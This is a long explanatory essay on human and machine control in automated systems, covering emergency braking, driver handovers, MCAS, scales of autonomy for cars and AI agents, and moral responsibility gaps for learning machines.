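Inagaki and Sheridan treat those errors separately. If the computer classifies a safe road as unsafe, it will warn or brake needlessly. This error is equally likely in both designs, but a false warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system, while unnecessary emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit hers. If she is already braking and the computer fails to detect this, the car brakes a little harder than she expected. This should be rare, since a car can easily detect whether its driver is pressing the brake pedal.

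The importance of false alarms depends on how often the computer faces each situation, which the model doesn't include. Suppose that for every unsafe moment with an inactive driver there are 10,000 safe ones, and that the computer misclassifies one safe moment in 1,000. With the numbers above, automatic braking would cause about 35 needless emergency stops for every extra crash it avoided. That might be worthwhile if the crashes are severe and the needless stops mostly harmless, but the formulas for avoiding a crash can't determine whether it is. Waiting for more sensor data reduces false alarms. It also favours automatic braking over a warning, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond, while automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response.

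In the other example, the driver makes the opposite mistake. She is about to change lanes and hasn't noticed a faster car coming up behind. The computer infers her intention, for instance from how often she looks in the side mirror, and checks whether the lane is clear. If it isn't, the computer can warn her, stiffen the wheel so that it is harder to turn (soft protection), or ignore her steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection again prevents the most crashes, because it works even if she doesn't change her mind.

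This example is less favourable to the machine because an intention is harder to detect than a foot on the brake. Drivers also disagree about what counts as a safe gap, so no single threshold will suit them all. When the computer wrongly judges a lane change to be unsafe, hard protection prevents it, while soft protection lets the driver override the computer.

Inagaki and colleagues compared these designs in a driving simulator. Drivers accepted automatic braking well, but they did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it was safer in the experiment. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but not one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer in the simulator never made a mistake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how drivers would react to one that sometimes does.

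"Final authority" can mean permission to act first or permission to make the final decision, and I would separate the two. Inagaki and Sheridan make a strong case that a machine should sometimes act first, but a weaker one that it should make the final decision. Their proposed compromise, soft protection, leaves that decision with the driver.

 When time is very short the difference shrinks, because emergency braking may be over before she could object.

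MCAS is a useful check on the model. It acted first and did what its designers had built it to do, so the assumption that the chosen action works was true. But MCAS misclassified the situation, and did so repeatedly because each new reading came from the same faulty sensor. A model of a single episode can't show how dangerous that repetition is. Permission to act first is therefore much safer for a brief action that the operator can permanently cancel than for one that restarts after she has opposed it.

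### A handover, step by step

In emergency braking, the machine briefly takes control. Handing control back to a person takes longer, and a careful handover has four steps. Suppose a car is doing nearly all the driving and detects roadworks ahead that it can't handle.

1. *Request.* The car tells the driver to take over, with a message on the display and a sound, while it can still drive safely.
2. *Acceptance.* She looks up, puts her hands on the wheel and starts to steer.
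3. *Confirmation.* The car detects her input and shows her that she now has control.
4. *Withdrawal.* The car stops steering.

Two pilots follow much the same steps when they swap control.

The human and the machine each act on their own record of who is in control, and the two records can differ. In a control deficit, each treats the other as in control, so neither does enough. For example, a driver might press the button that activates the system and look down at her phone, assuming that pressing it has handed over control, when the car has rejected the request because it can't detect the lane markings. In a control surplus, each treats itself as in control, so both act. The driver might steer left around a pothole while the car steers right to stay in its lane.

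HAVEit's designers considered a control deficit more dangerous than a surplus, because a car that nobody is steering may crash. They found that a surplus mainly annoyed the driver, and that the car could resolve it by giving her more control. This ranking depends on whether the human can overpower the automation. In the 737 MAX, the pilots and MCAS moved the nose in opposite directions, and this surplus was deadly because the pilots couldn't reliably overcome MCAS's inputs.

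To prevent deficits, HAVEit used interlocked transitions, in which a transfer is complete only when the side that started it has clear evidence that the other side has taken over. The car kept driving until the driver either had her hands on the wheel and was pushing on it or a pedal, or had pressed a button for a lower level of automation. If she didn't respond in time, the car carried out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, stopping safely and staying there until she took over.

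An interlock confirms that the driver has accepted control, but not that she can use it. The test-track drivers who crashed after half an hour of reliable automation also had their hands on the wheel.

### If the driver doesn't respond

At SAE Level 3 (conditional driving automation), the car does all the driving in certain conditions. The driver may do other things but must take over when the car signals a request. Under SAE's 2016 definition, the car disengages some time after this request. *Special issue on shared and cooperative control* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) introduces a critique by Inagaki and Sheridan, who argue that this definition is a poor target for engineers.

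They compare different designs for the request. In another invented example, a car makes 1,000 requests. The driver takes over in 950 cases, realises that she can't cope in 30, and doesn't react in 20. If the car disengages at the deadline regardless, nobody controls it in 50 cases. If she can refuse the request, and the car then makes a minimum-risk manoeuvre, that number falls to 20. If the car disengages only after she has taken over, the number falls to zero. The worst design is for the car to disengage almost immediately, because fewer drivers then manage to take over.

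Let *p* be the probability that she takes over, *b* the benefit when the car handles the situation alone, and *c* the harm when nobody controls it. Waiting for her to take over is better than disengaging at the deadline by (1 − *p*) × (*b* + *c*). This can be positive even if the car copes poorly alone, provided it does better than a car that nobody is driving.

In Inagaki and Sheridan's design, the car can always bring itself to a safe stop, but the driver must still respond to its requests. They argue that this requirement distinguishes the design from Level 4, where the car needs no human fallback and the driver doesn't have to respond. They want SAE either to revise Level 3 or to add a level between 3 and 4. The dispute is partly about labels, but whichever label is used, a car shouldn't withdraw just because time has run out.

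They also consider having the car slow down when it asks the driver to take over, which gives her more time and may make her more likely to do so. Making her more likely to take over helps if the car disengages at a deadline. If the car waits for her, it helps only when she would handle the situation better than the car would.

### What the experiments found

*Towards Highly Automated Driving* (Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues, 2010) describes HAVEit's first simulator test of handovers. Eight people drove by hand and eight used the automation for 50 minutes on a two-lane motorway, with occasional situations that the car couldn't handle. The drivers using the automation had no serious problems taking over when the car prompted them, and they responded especially fast when they knew the system's limits and could predict them. Afterwards, they seemed to drive no worse than the people who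 had driven by hand throughout.

But they reacted later than the manual drivers to sudden events that the system failed to detect. An interlock can't help there, because the car never requests a handover. No takeover in this test led to a critical situation, but eight drivers are far too few to rule out a rare failure. Some drivers also complained that having to stay attentive even at high levels of automation made the automation less useful to them.

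Later HAVEit tests compared ways for the driver to take control using the accelerator, the brake or the steering wheel. Drivers understood all of them, though some were closer to what they expected. They also understood and accepted handovers that the car started when it detected drowsiness.

AdaptIVe's *Project Final Report* (2017) lists a minimum-risk manoeuvre among the advances from its demonstration cars. Some danger remains even after the manoeuvre, for example when the car has stopped on the hard shoulder with the driver asleep. Designers must also decide what the car should do if the driver wakes up halfway through and grabs the wheel. Accepting her steering respects her authority but may give control to someone who doesn't yet know where she is.

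*Highly Automated Driving* explores a gradual handover. In earlier studies, the driver was given the steering all at once and needed some time to stabilise the car. Reducing the motor's force step by step might make the transition smoother. The drawback is that the driver and the motor, by design, both steer for a period, and she may find it hard to tell how much of the car's movement she is causing.

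### Permission to override is not control

An operator can have the authority to override a machine without being in control of it. A manufacturer confuses the two if it argues that she was in control because she could have overridden the machine at any time. The mistake is easy to make because "could" may mean either that she had permission to override or that she was able to do so effectively. The manual can establish her permission, but her ability depends on what was happening at the time.

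An override gives an operator control only if she can use it to complete the control loop in time. Her action must also have enough physical power to overcome the machine's, the machine must not undo it a few seconds later, and she must be able to handle the situation once the machine has stopped. The Lion Air pilots had permission to override MCAS throughout the flight, but they had not identified it as the system they were fighting.

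Designers sometimes keep an override even when they know the operator can't use it well. In HAVEit's emergency mode, the car took over because the driver would react too slowly, yet the driver could still take back control. The designers allowed this because the law required that drivers always be able to override the automation. The override may be worth having, since the car might brake for a shadow. But in a real emergency it gives the driver very little control, and a frightened driver who uses it could make things worse.

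When events are slow, it is much safer to infer that a person who may override a machine is in control of it. If a ship on autopilot drifts off course in open water and the officer on watch checks its position every ten minutes, she has plenty of time to override the autopilot. She can be in control without touching anything, because she would notice the drift and correct it.

A person can have control without an override. A passenger in a lift can't take over the motor, but she chooses the floor and reliably gets there.

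## Autonomy as self-sufficiency and as self-direction

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, an entity's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A lift has plenty of self-sufficiency because it reaches the fourth floor without any help from its passenger, but it has almost no self-directedness because the passenger chooses the floor. Whether the lift counts as autonomous depends on which sense the speaker has in mind.

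For a machine, self-sufficiency is a kind of ability. Self-direction depends mostly on authority, because people usually decide how much a machine may do without human approval.

### Four systems

Since either kind of independence can be high or low, there are four combinations. Bradshaw and colleagues name a typical problem for each one.

| System | Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | Typical problem |
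|---|---|---|---|
| An underwater vehicle that a pilot steers by joystick | Low | Low | Burden: the pilot does nearly everything |
| The early Mars rovers | High | Low | Under-reliance: people leave the machine's abilities unused |
| A cheap robot vacuum cleaner that sets its own route and hours | Low | High | Over-trust: the machine has more freedom than it can handle |
| A distant spacecraft running NASA's Remote Agent software | High | High | Poor understanding: people can't tell what the machine is doing |

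NASA designed the Remote Agent for spacecraft so far away that a signal from Earth would arrive too late to deal with an urgent problem. People still chose the mission, so "high" self-directedness means only that nobody directs the spacecraft from moment to moment. Self-sufficiency depends on the setting. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a thermostat able to manage a house well would be useless outdoors in Antarctica.

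The early rovers could do more than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a failure would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they want designers to raise self-sufficiency and self-directedness together. But whether NASA relied on the rovers too little depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that letting a rover plan its own drive saves half a day of work, that losing the rover would set the work back 1,000 days, and that close supervision prevents the loss. Letting it drive alone is worthwhile only if it would be lost in fewer than one drive in 2,000. NASA would therefore be right to supervise even a highly self-sufficient rover that drives safely 999 times in 1,000.

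### What the scales rank

Most people who measure autonomy use a scale of levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces such scales to one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. In the form that researchers usually quote, its ten levels are:

1. The human does everything.
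2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if she asks.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it.
10. It chooses and acts without regard to the human.

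The steps change different things. From level 1 to level 4, the computer does more of the choosing. At level 5 it needs the human's consent to act, while at level 6 it can act if she doesn't object, as when an airliner descends after a countdown unless the crew cancels. Between levels 7 and 9, only the information the human receives changes.

Sheridan's levels don't measure ability. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz observe in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that the levels assume the machine is capable and specify who starts, stops or intervenes in its behaviour. A computer that always chose badly could therefore still be at level 10.

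In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. A designer rates the automation of each function separately instead of giving the whole system one rating. A collision warning rates high on acquiring and analysing information but low on selecting and carrying out an action. Automatic emergency braking rates high on all four. The ratings measure how much of each function the machine performs, but not how well it performs it or who permitted it to.

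The driving levels also rank the division of work, but they combine it into one number. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines them by the roles of the human and the automation. Level 1 automates either steering or speed, and Level 2 automates both. At Level 3 the system also monitors the road. At Level 4 it no longer needs a human to take over when something goes wrong, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a human could.

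SAE International uses "role" to mean what the designers expect of someone, not what she does. A driver who ignores the road while her cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can be at different levels on the same trip. SAE International also excludes automatic emergency braking from the levels because it acts only for a moment. A Level 0 car may therefore brake hard without a command from the driver, so the level is a poor guide to what a car may do on its own.

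SAE International discourages the word "autonomous" altogether. People had come to use it for any automated vehicle, including those that depend on outside equipment for important functions. A speaker quoted in SAE's own magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), said the standard had deprecated the word from the start.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without its user. Their five levels rank how involved the user is, and each is named after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they imagine the same agent at all five levels. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and a user has asked it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

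At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research herself while the agent suggests search terms. At level 2 she is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent and can take over any of it. A level 3 *consultant* can pause the agent or comment on its plan, but may be unable to take control directly. The agent contacts a level 4 *approver* only when it is stuck, for example because it needs a password, or when an important action needs her approval. A level 5 *observer* can only read the agent's logs and switch it off.

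Feng and colleagues want to keep autonomy separate from capability, but their proposed test depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, and if it scores above a threshold, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the evaluator gradually adds help until the agent passes, and the amount of help determines its level. An agent that works for hours without consulting anyone and gets most things wrong would need a lot of help to pass, so the test would put it at a low level even though in use it acts without its user. The test measures self-sufficiency, but this agent is dangerous because it combines little self-sufficiency with a lot of self-directedness.

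Accounts of autonomy often mix ability with freedom from supervision. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. One taxonomy in that compendium ranges from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do every task without oversight or control. The highest level therefore adds the absence of supervision to a scale that starts with ability alone.

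### Can one number be enough?

The rover can do more without help than the vacuum cleaner, but the vacuum cleaner has more freedom. A single autonomy score must rank one above the other or rank them equally, and no fact about the machines determines which ranking is right. Bradshaw and colleagues make this objection when they write that levels of autonomy have no consistent order.

Bradshaw and colleagues also cite the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense and recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. The Board argued that a mission involves many functions, which change as it proceeds and often run at the same time. The human and computer can share the work differently in each function, so a vehicle doesn't operate at one level. Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels encourage designers to think about splitting up tasks,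 when many of the hard problems are about teamwork, such as letting people see what the machine will do next.

Even self-sufficiency is hard to express as one number. Goodrich and colleagues define a robot's *behaviour potential* as the set of all courses of events that its program can produce, from any starting situation, within a time limit. Its *success potential* is the part of that set in which it reaches its goal. *Fulfilment* measures how little the robot needs help:

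fulfilment = size of success potential ÷ size of behaviour potential

A thermostat has a fulfilment of 1 if it only has to keep a room cool and its air conditioner is powerful enough. Suppose it can produce 100 courses of events and succeeds in all of them, while a delivery robot can produce 10,000 and succeeds in 9,000. The thermostat needs less help, but the robot has 90 times as many ways to succeed. The ratio also doesn't depend on how often each situation arises, so a robot that fails in only one situation scores well even if it meets that situation every morning.

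The defence of levels is practical. SAE International intends them to clarify the driver's role, settle which vehicles a law covers, and save time in discussion. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation used the six driving levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how the standard first gave engineers a common vocabulary and later expanded to include the human's roles.

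Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, make a similar case from inside the oil company ExxonMobil, where lawyers, risk managers and engineers all have to assess AI systems. If a framework is too complicated, they may apply it inconsistently or ignore it.

These are good reasons to use simple categories, but they don't require a single number. Zheng and colleagues themselves use two five-step scales. One ranks a system's capability, from C1 to C5, and the other ranks the autonomy the company allows it, from A1 to A5. A lawyer who reads "C4, A3" can see at once that the system is allowed to do less than it is capable of.

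A single level number is enough when a rule depends on only one question. A legislator who wants to let people read while the car drives needs only the line between Level 2 and Level 3, because the driver may stop watching the road starting at Level 3. The number is misleading when people treat it as a grade and assume that a Level 3 car drives better or more safely than a Level 2 car.

### Self-government by reasons

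Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by autonomy. An autonomous person governs herself by reasons, which includes asking whether her aims are worth having and changing them if they aren't. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, holds that full autonomy requires a life-plan that the agent has worked out for itself and can change as it learns more. He contrasts this with a milder sense, in which a machine is autonomous if people cede significant control to it in some domain. Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons are autonomous only in the milder sense.

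Someone can have full autonomy with very little self-sufficiency. A patient on a ventilator depends on a machine for every breath, but if she understands her treatment and refuses it, she is governing herself. A warehouse robot, by contrast, may run for a month without help and without evaluating whether the boxes need moving.

Wheeler doesn't claim that this difference must always separate people from machines. He builds on the philosopher Margaret Boden, who treats autonomy as a matter of degree with three aspects: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than from an outside designer, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. A machine can have some of each. For example, a program that learns from experience has some of the first.

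Having one of them doesn't prove much, though. Simulated birds can form a flock with no leader or overall plan by following three simple rules about their neighbours, but even slime moulds organise themselves. Wheeler also thinks Boden's account leaves out the life-plan. He suggests that a machine might come closer to having a life-plan if it could adopt new values and desires in response to evidence, and he takes seriously the idea that statistical methods already common in AI could help with this. This is a possible research programme and doesn't show that any existing machine has a life-plan.

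### Autonomy as the absence of a mandate

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, defines an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, and delegated otherwise. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on someone's behalf, which that person created by authorising it and can revoke. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's skill or its ability to choose its own aims. A self-driving car is therefore delegated, however well it drives, if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An AI agent that writes code for a developer is also delegated, while one that plays a game against itself is autonomous.

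Where an agent's goals come from does not affect whether it is autonomous. If a company wrote an agent's goals and then gave up all authority over how the agent pursued them, the agent would be autonomous, even if the company still owned it and could shut it down. Ferreira treats the power to shut an agent down as separate from that authority, and wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who holds this power.

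The definition clearly separates autonomous agents from delegated ones, and it makes people ask who can withdraw an agent's permission. But it describes the agent's relation to other people, not how the agent behaves. If the only person with a mandate revokes it, a delegated agent becomes autonomous even if the program keeps running unchanged. An agent that ignores its instructions remains delegated as long as its mandate stands, because Ferreira classes its behaviour as a violation, though most people would say it has become more autonomous. Authority is also hard to distinguish from control of the off switch, since an owner who shuts an agent down whenever she dislikes what it does is governing its behaviour, if crudely. It is clearer to say that an agent that the definition calls autonomous has no mandate, and to keep "autonomy" for independence.

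### The operator's autonomy

The people in a human-machine system need some autonomy too. Control serves the controller's preferences, so if someone else decides everything an operator does, she is not in control.

Suppose a bank employee reviews loans that a program recommends. Her manager expects 60 approvals an hour and makes her defend every refusal in writing. She can recognise a bad loan and has the authority to refuse it, but she approves whatever the program recommends, no matter what she thinks of the loan. She lacks the self-directedness to control which loans the bank makes.

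She also needs some self-sufficiency. If everything she knows about a loan comes from the program's summary, the facts it includes may settle her decision. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, notes that an agent that controls itself can sometimes be controlled by controlling the outside factors that lead it to act predictably. A display can have this effect on an operator even if nobody intended it.

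How much autonomy an agent needs depends on what the agent is supposed to control. A sailor whose captain has ordered her to steer due east didn't choose the course, but she controls the ship's heading if she can decide how to move the rudder. She would need more autonomy to control where the ship goes.

A person can be autonomous or in control without being completely independent. Wheeler gives the example of a footballer who can't control the wind but allows for it, or even uses it, to score from a free kick. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a Navy SEAL, whom people think of as highly autonomous, depends on his team for work that no one person could do. An operator can rely on a machine for much of her information and still be in control, provided she has some way to notice when the machine is wrong and is free to act on what she notices.

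### Capability as licence, independence as moral agency

The third common confusion is to infer other properties, such as permission, from a machine's independence. An agent that can do a task alone is not necessarily permitted to do so. Human organisations routinely make this distinction, as when a junior doctor is able to perform an operation but still needs a senior colleague's approval.

Zheng and colleagues describe two AI systems that ExxonMobil keeps one level of autonomy below what they can do. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. When asked, it can plan and carry out the whole job, but a person must supervise it and approve important actions because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out analyses that people define, but it may only advise on what to do in the field, because nobody can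 undo the mistake if an engineer installs the wrong equipment down a well.

Bradshaw and colleagues might see under-reliance here, while Zheng and colleagues call such a gap a deliberate choice. The rover calculation suggests either could be right, depending on the costs. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates or costs for the two systems, so their cases show that a company can separate permission from capability, but not that this company chose the right levels.

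A system's capability sets an upper limit on the autonomy it should be permitted. Zheng and colleagues assess what a system can do, rule out any level of autonomy beyond that, and then ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company shouldn't deploy the system in that form.

Needing permission also does not guarantee that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs its user's approval first. If approval takes one click, the two agents pose similar risks.

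The other form of the confusion is to treat a machine's independence as moral agency. After a crash, people might naturally say "the car decided not to brake" and then conclude that the car is to blame. "Decided" here means only that a program selected an action without a person intervening. Blame makes sense only for an agent that can understand reasons, such as the danger to a pedestrian, and act on them. Wheeler concludes that a self-driving car, with its lower-grade autonomy, is not a blameworthy moral agent.

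More independence of the same kind wouldn't make the car a moral agent. A thermostat that runs for forty years without repair is no closer to being one than a thermostat that breaks after a week. Bradshaw and colleagues write that only people are held responsible for consequences, which is true of current practice but doesn't rule out a future machine that governs itself by reasons. People might have grounds to blame such a machine because it could respond to reasons, not because of how long it could run unattended. Even though the car isn't a moral agent, people may still be to blame for the crash, because they decided how independently it would drive.

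## Responsibility and the control it presupposes

The people who decide how independently a car drives are to blame for a crash only if they had enough control and knowledge. It helps to separate blame from the other meanings of "responsible" before asking how much control and knowledge is enough.

### Hart's captain

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a ship's captain who was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. On his last voyage the captain got drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship. He insisted the winter storms were responsible. Some suspected he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. His career showed he was not a responsible person. The courts found him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for many deaths.

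Hart grouped these uses into four senses. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists them as role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility. The philosopher Nicole Vincent later retold Hart's story and distinguished six senses, counting responsible character and responsibility for an outcome separately. People usually have outcome responsibility in mind when they blame someone for a past event.

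| Kind | The captain | The motorway driver |
|---|---|---|
| Role | His duty is to keep everyone aboard safe | Her duty is to watch the road and step in |
| Causal | His drinking and the storms helped to sink the ship | Her late braking and some ice helped to cause a crash |
| Capacity | He is sane | She can understand a danger and act on it |
| Character | He has been careless for years | She always puts her phone away before driving |
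| Outcome | He deserves blame for the deaths | She deserves blame for a crash if she was texting |
| Liability | A court punishes him or makes him pay | Her insurer pays for the other car |

A claim in one row doesn't establish a claim in another. For instance, a careful driver can do something stupid once and deserve blame for it.

A person has her role before the event for which she may later be blamed. If she fails in a duty, she becomes a candidate for blame but may not deserve any. If the motorway driver has her first epileptic seizure, she stops supervising the car but is not to blame for that. A teenager who drops a stone on the car from a bridge is to blame for the crash, although he had no role in the driving. When the Dutch vehicle authority insists that the driver "remains responsible", it gives her a duty but can't settle in advance whether she will deserve blame for a particular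 crash.

### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers widely accept three conditions for blame, though they disagree about the details. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) state them in *Artificial agents*, the first is that the person is a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The second, the control condition, is that she had causal control, meaning that she performed the action or caused the outcome. The third, the knowledge condition, is that she knew or should have known that she was doing wrong or that the consequences would be unacceptable.

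A person can cause an outcome without controlling it, where control means keeping a situation where one wants it. A driver who swerves because a wasp has stung her eyelid causes the swerve but doesn't control it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would treat the sting as an excuse, which is one of three things that can defeat blame. An excuse concerns the particular situation, such as sudden dizziness, or a camera that a garage knocked out of alignment without telling her. A justification is a stronger competing obligation, as when the driver crosses a solid line to avoid a child. An exemption applies to someone who isn't a full moral agent, such as a toddler who grabs the wheel.

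Blame for harm caused by a complicated machine depends largely on what people should have known. Hardly anyone can predict exactly what a driving system will do, so few people could be blamed if blame required an exact prediction. Porter's (2021) thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, is about harms that nobody foresaw. Somebody should have foreseen some of these harms. If a driver clicks through the tutorial without reading it and so never learns that her car may ignore stationary objects, her ignorance is a poor excuse. She has a much better excuse if the manufacturer had tested the car carefully and didn't know either. Moral blame requires fault, unlike the strict liability that courts sometimes impose.

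### Guidance control

Philosophers have long disputed how much control blame requires. Some think that a responsible person must be able to escape the influence of her genes, upbringing and circumstances, while others doubt that anyone can. Compatibilists reply that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of guidance control (1998) is an influential compatibilist account, which *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapted to machines.

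Guidance control has two conditions. The process that leads to the person's action must be *moderately responsive to reasons*, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in danger outside may recognise that he ought to help, but his phobia can still stop him from leaving the house. The process must also be *the person's own*. She must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may reasonably praise or blame her for the effects. Brainwashing can produce a process that responds well to reasons but isn't the person's own.

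Guidance control doesn't require that the person could have brought about a different result. Suppose the driver brakes for a child, and the emergency brake would have stopped the car half a second later if she had done nothing. The car would not have hit the child even if she had failed to brake, but she deserves the credit because she stopped when she saw the child and would not have braked for a leaf. Hypothetical cases such as the leaf matter only as a test of how her decision process works.

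The second condition also covers decisions that people hand over to something else. If someone settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she can't blame the coin for the result, because she chose to rely on a process she knew to be random.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A very drunk driver who runs someone over doesn't have guidance control at that moment, because he can hardly recognise a reason to brake, let alone act on it. But he had guidance control when he started drinking, and he knew then that he would be driving home and might cause a serious accident. His responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If someone had drugged his tea without his knowledge, responsibility would trace back to that person.

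Tracing gives the right answer for the driver who was looking at her phone and saw the obstacle too late to brake. She is to blame because she picked up the phone when she could have left it alone, knowing that she had to supervise the car. The attentive driver who still hit the obstacle made no such choice, so she could be to blame only because of something else she did, such as driving too fast for the distance she could see.

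The earlier choice has to meet both the control condition and the knowledge condition. If a driver takes a medicine that no doctor knew caused drowsiness and falls asleep at the wheel, she isn't to blame for the crash, even though she chose to take the medicine.

Blame can trace back to more than one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who will have to rely on a collision-avoidance system in an emergency that leaves her no time to think. Before the flight, she should check, or have someone else check, that the system will let her do what she ought to do. If she skips a check she could have made, and the system later prevents her from avoiding a collision, her responsibility traces back to the skipped check. But she can't inspect everything, so she has to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them neglected a duty, the blame may trace back to that person.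 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

With simple products, it is usually clear who is responsible. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. With more complicated machines, the operator learns from the manual how the machine will behave. This knowledge gives her control over it, and by switching it on she accepts responsibility for what it does within its specification.

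*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that this arrangement fails for machines that learn. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. An artificial neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so the programmer can only test how it behaves. Some machines also keep learning in use by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. In one of the paper's examples, the lifts in a tall office building adapt to traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should wait there, and afterwards they should stop doing so. Suppose the lifts get this wrong and leave an executive stranded for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks the manufacturer cannot justly be blamed, because it could not have predicted or prevented this particular failure.

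The whole argument has seven steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over its behaviour.
2. If the machine's own program chose a harmful action, and no command from the operator caused it, the operator did not control that action. *(This premise equates control with the operator's direct control.)*
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so its makers could neither predict nor prevent a particular harmful action, and they did not control it either.
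4. Often nobody else could control it, because the machine has more information than a supervisor, works too fast for one, or is there because no expert is available.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for such an action.
6. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the work.
7. Therefore there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible, and moral practice and the law must find a way to deal with them.

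Premise 2 comes from an example about a Mars rover that learns which kinds of ground are easy to cross. The rover falls into a hole, and Matthias concludes that the operator is obviously not responsible, because the cause was "not a manual control command" but a decision by the rover's software. The encyclopaedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also summarises his view as tying responsibility to how far people can directly control a machine or intervene in what it does. But suppose the operator had sent the rover into a field that she knew to be full of holes, to save a day's driving. She would still be to blame for losing the rover, even though she never commanded it to enter a hole.

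This shows that "control" is ambiguous in the argument. If it means direct control in every premise, premise 1 is false, because the drunk driver is responsible despite having no meaningful direct control. If it includes control through earlier choices, premise 1 may be true, but premises 2 and 3 no longer follow from the fact that the machine chose the action. Matthias takes his notion of control from Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory doesn't require a command at the moment of action.

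Premise 3 has a second weakness, which is that knowing how often a machine fails often does help to decide whether its maker is to blame. Matthias concedes in a footnote that makers may know this, but he thinks such statistics don't help with the question of responsibility. In another of his examples, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. If a company sells 20,000 of these dogs, and its tests suggest that one in 5,000 will injure a child each year, it can't predict which dogs will do it, but it can expect about four injuries a year. Similarly, drunk drivers can be to blame even though they can't predict whom they will hit. Matthias comes close to admitting this in another footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* a dangerous lift without a proper warning. He calls that a different point, but I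 think it is the main one, because the manufacturer controlled the choice to sell the machine.

His argument works for some cases. If the company tested the dogs carefully, had no reason to expect galloping, and sold them to parents who used them as intended, nobody met the conditions for blame. But it is unclear why this should trouble us more than other accidents. Matthias describes an ordinary remote-controlled rover that is lost in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to reach it. Nobody is responsible for that loss, he writes, and society bears the cost. A *responsibility gap* has to be worse than that, a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. The seven steps don't explain why harms caused by learning machines call for blame when the loss of the rover doesn't.

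### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven respond by specifying what kind of control designers should preserve. They call it meaningful human control, a phrase from the political debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They build two necessary conditions for it from the two conditions of guidance control.

The *tracking* condition is that the whole system of people and machines responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Tracking something means varying with it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. A system can give good results while tracking the wrong thing. A program once learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, apparently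 without fail, by checking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A test for tracking therefore has to include situations that haven't happened yet.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that people may rightly blame her for those effects or react to her morally in some other way. The condition applies the idea behind the drunk driver's case to a chain of people and machines. It is also meant to prevent harm, because someone who knows a machine's limits and knows that she will have to answer for it has a reason to act before anything goes wrong.

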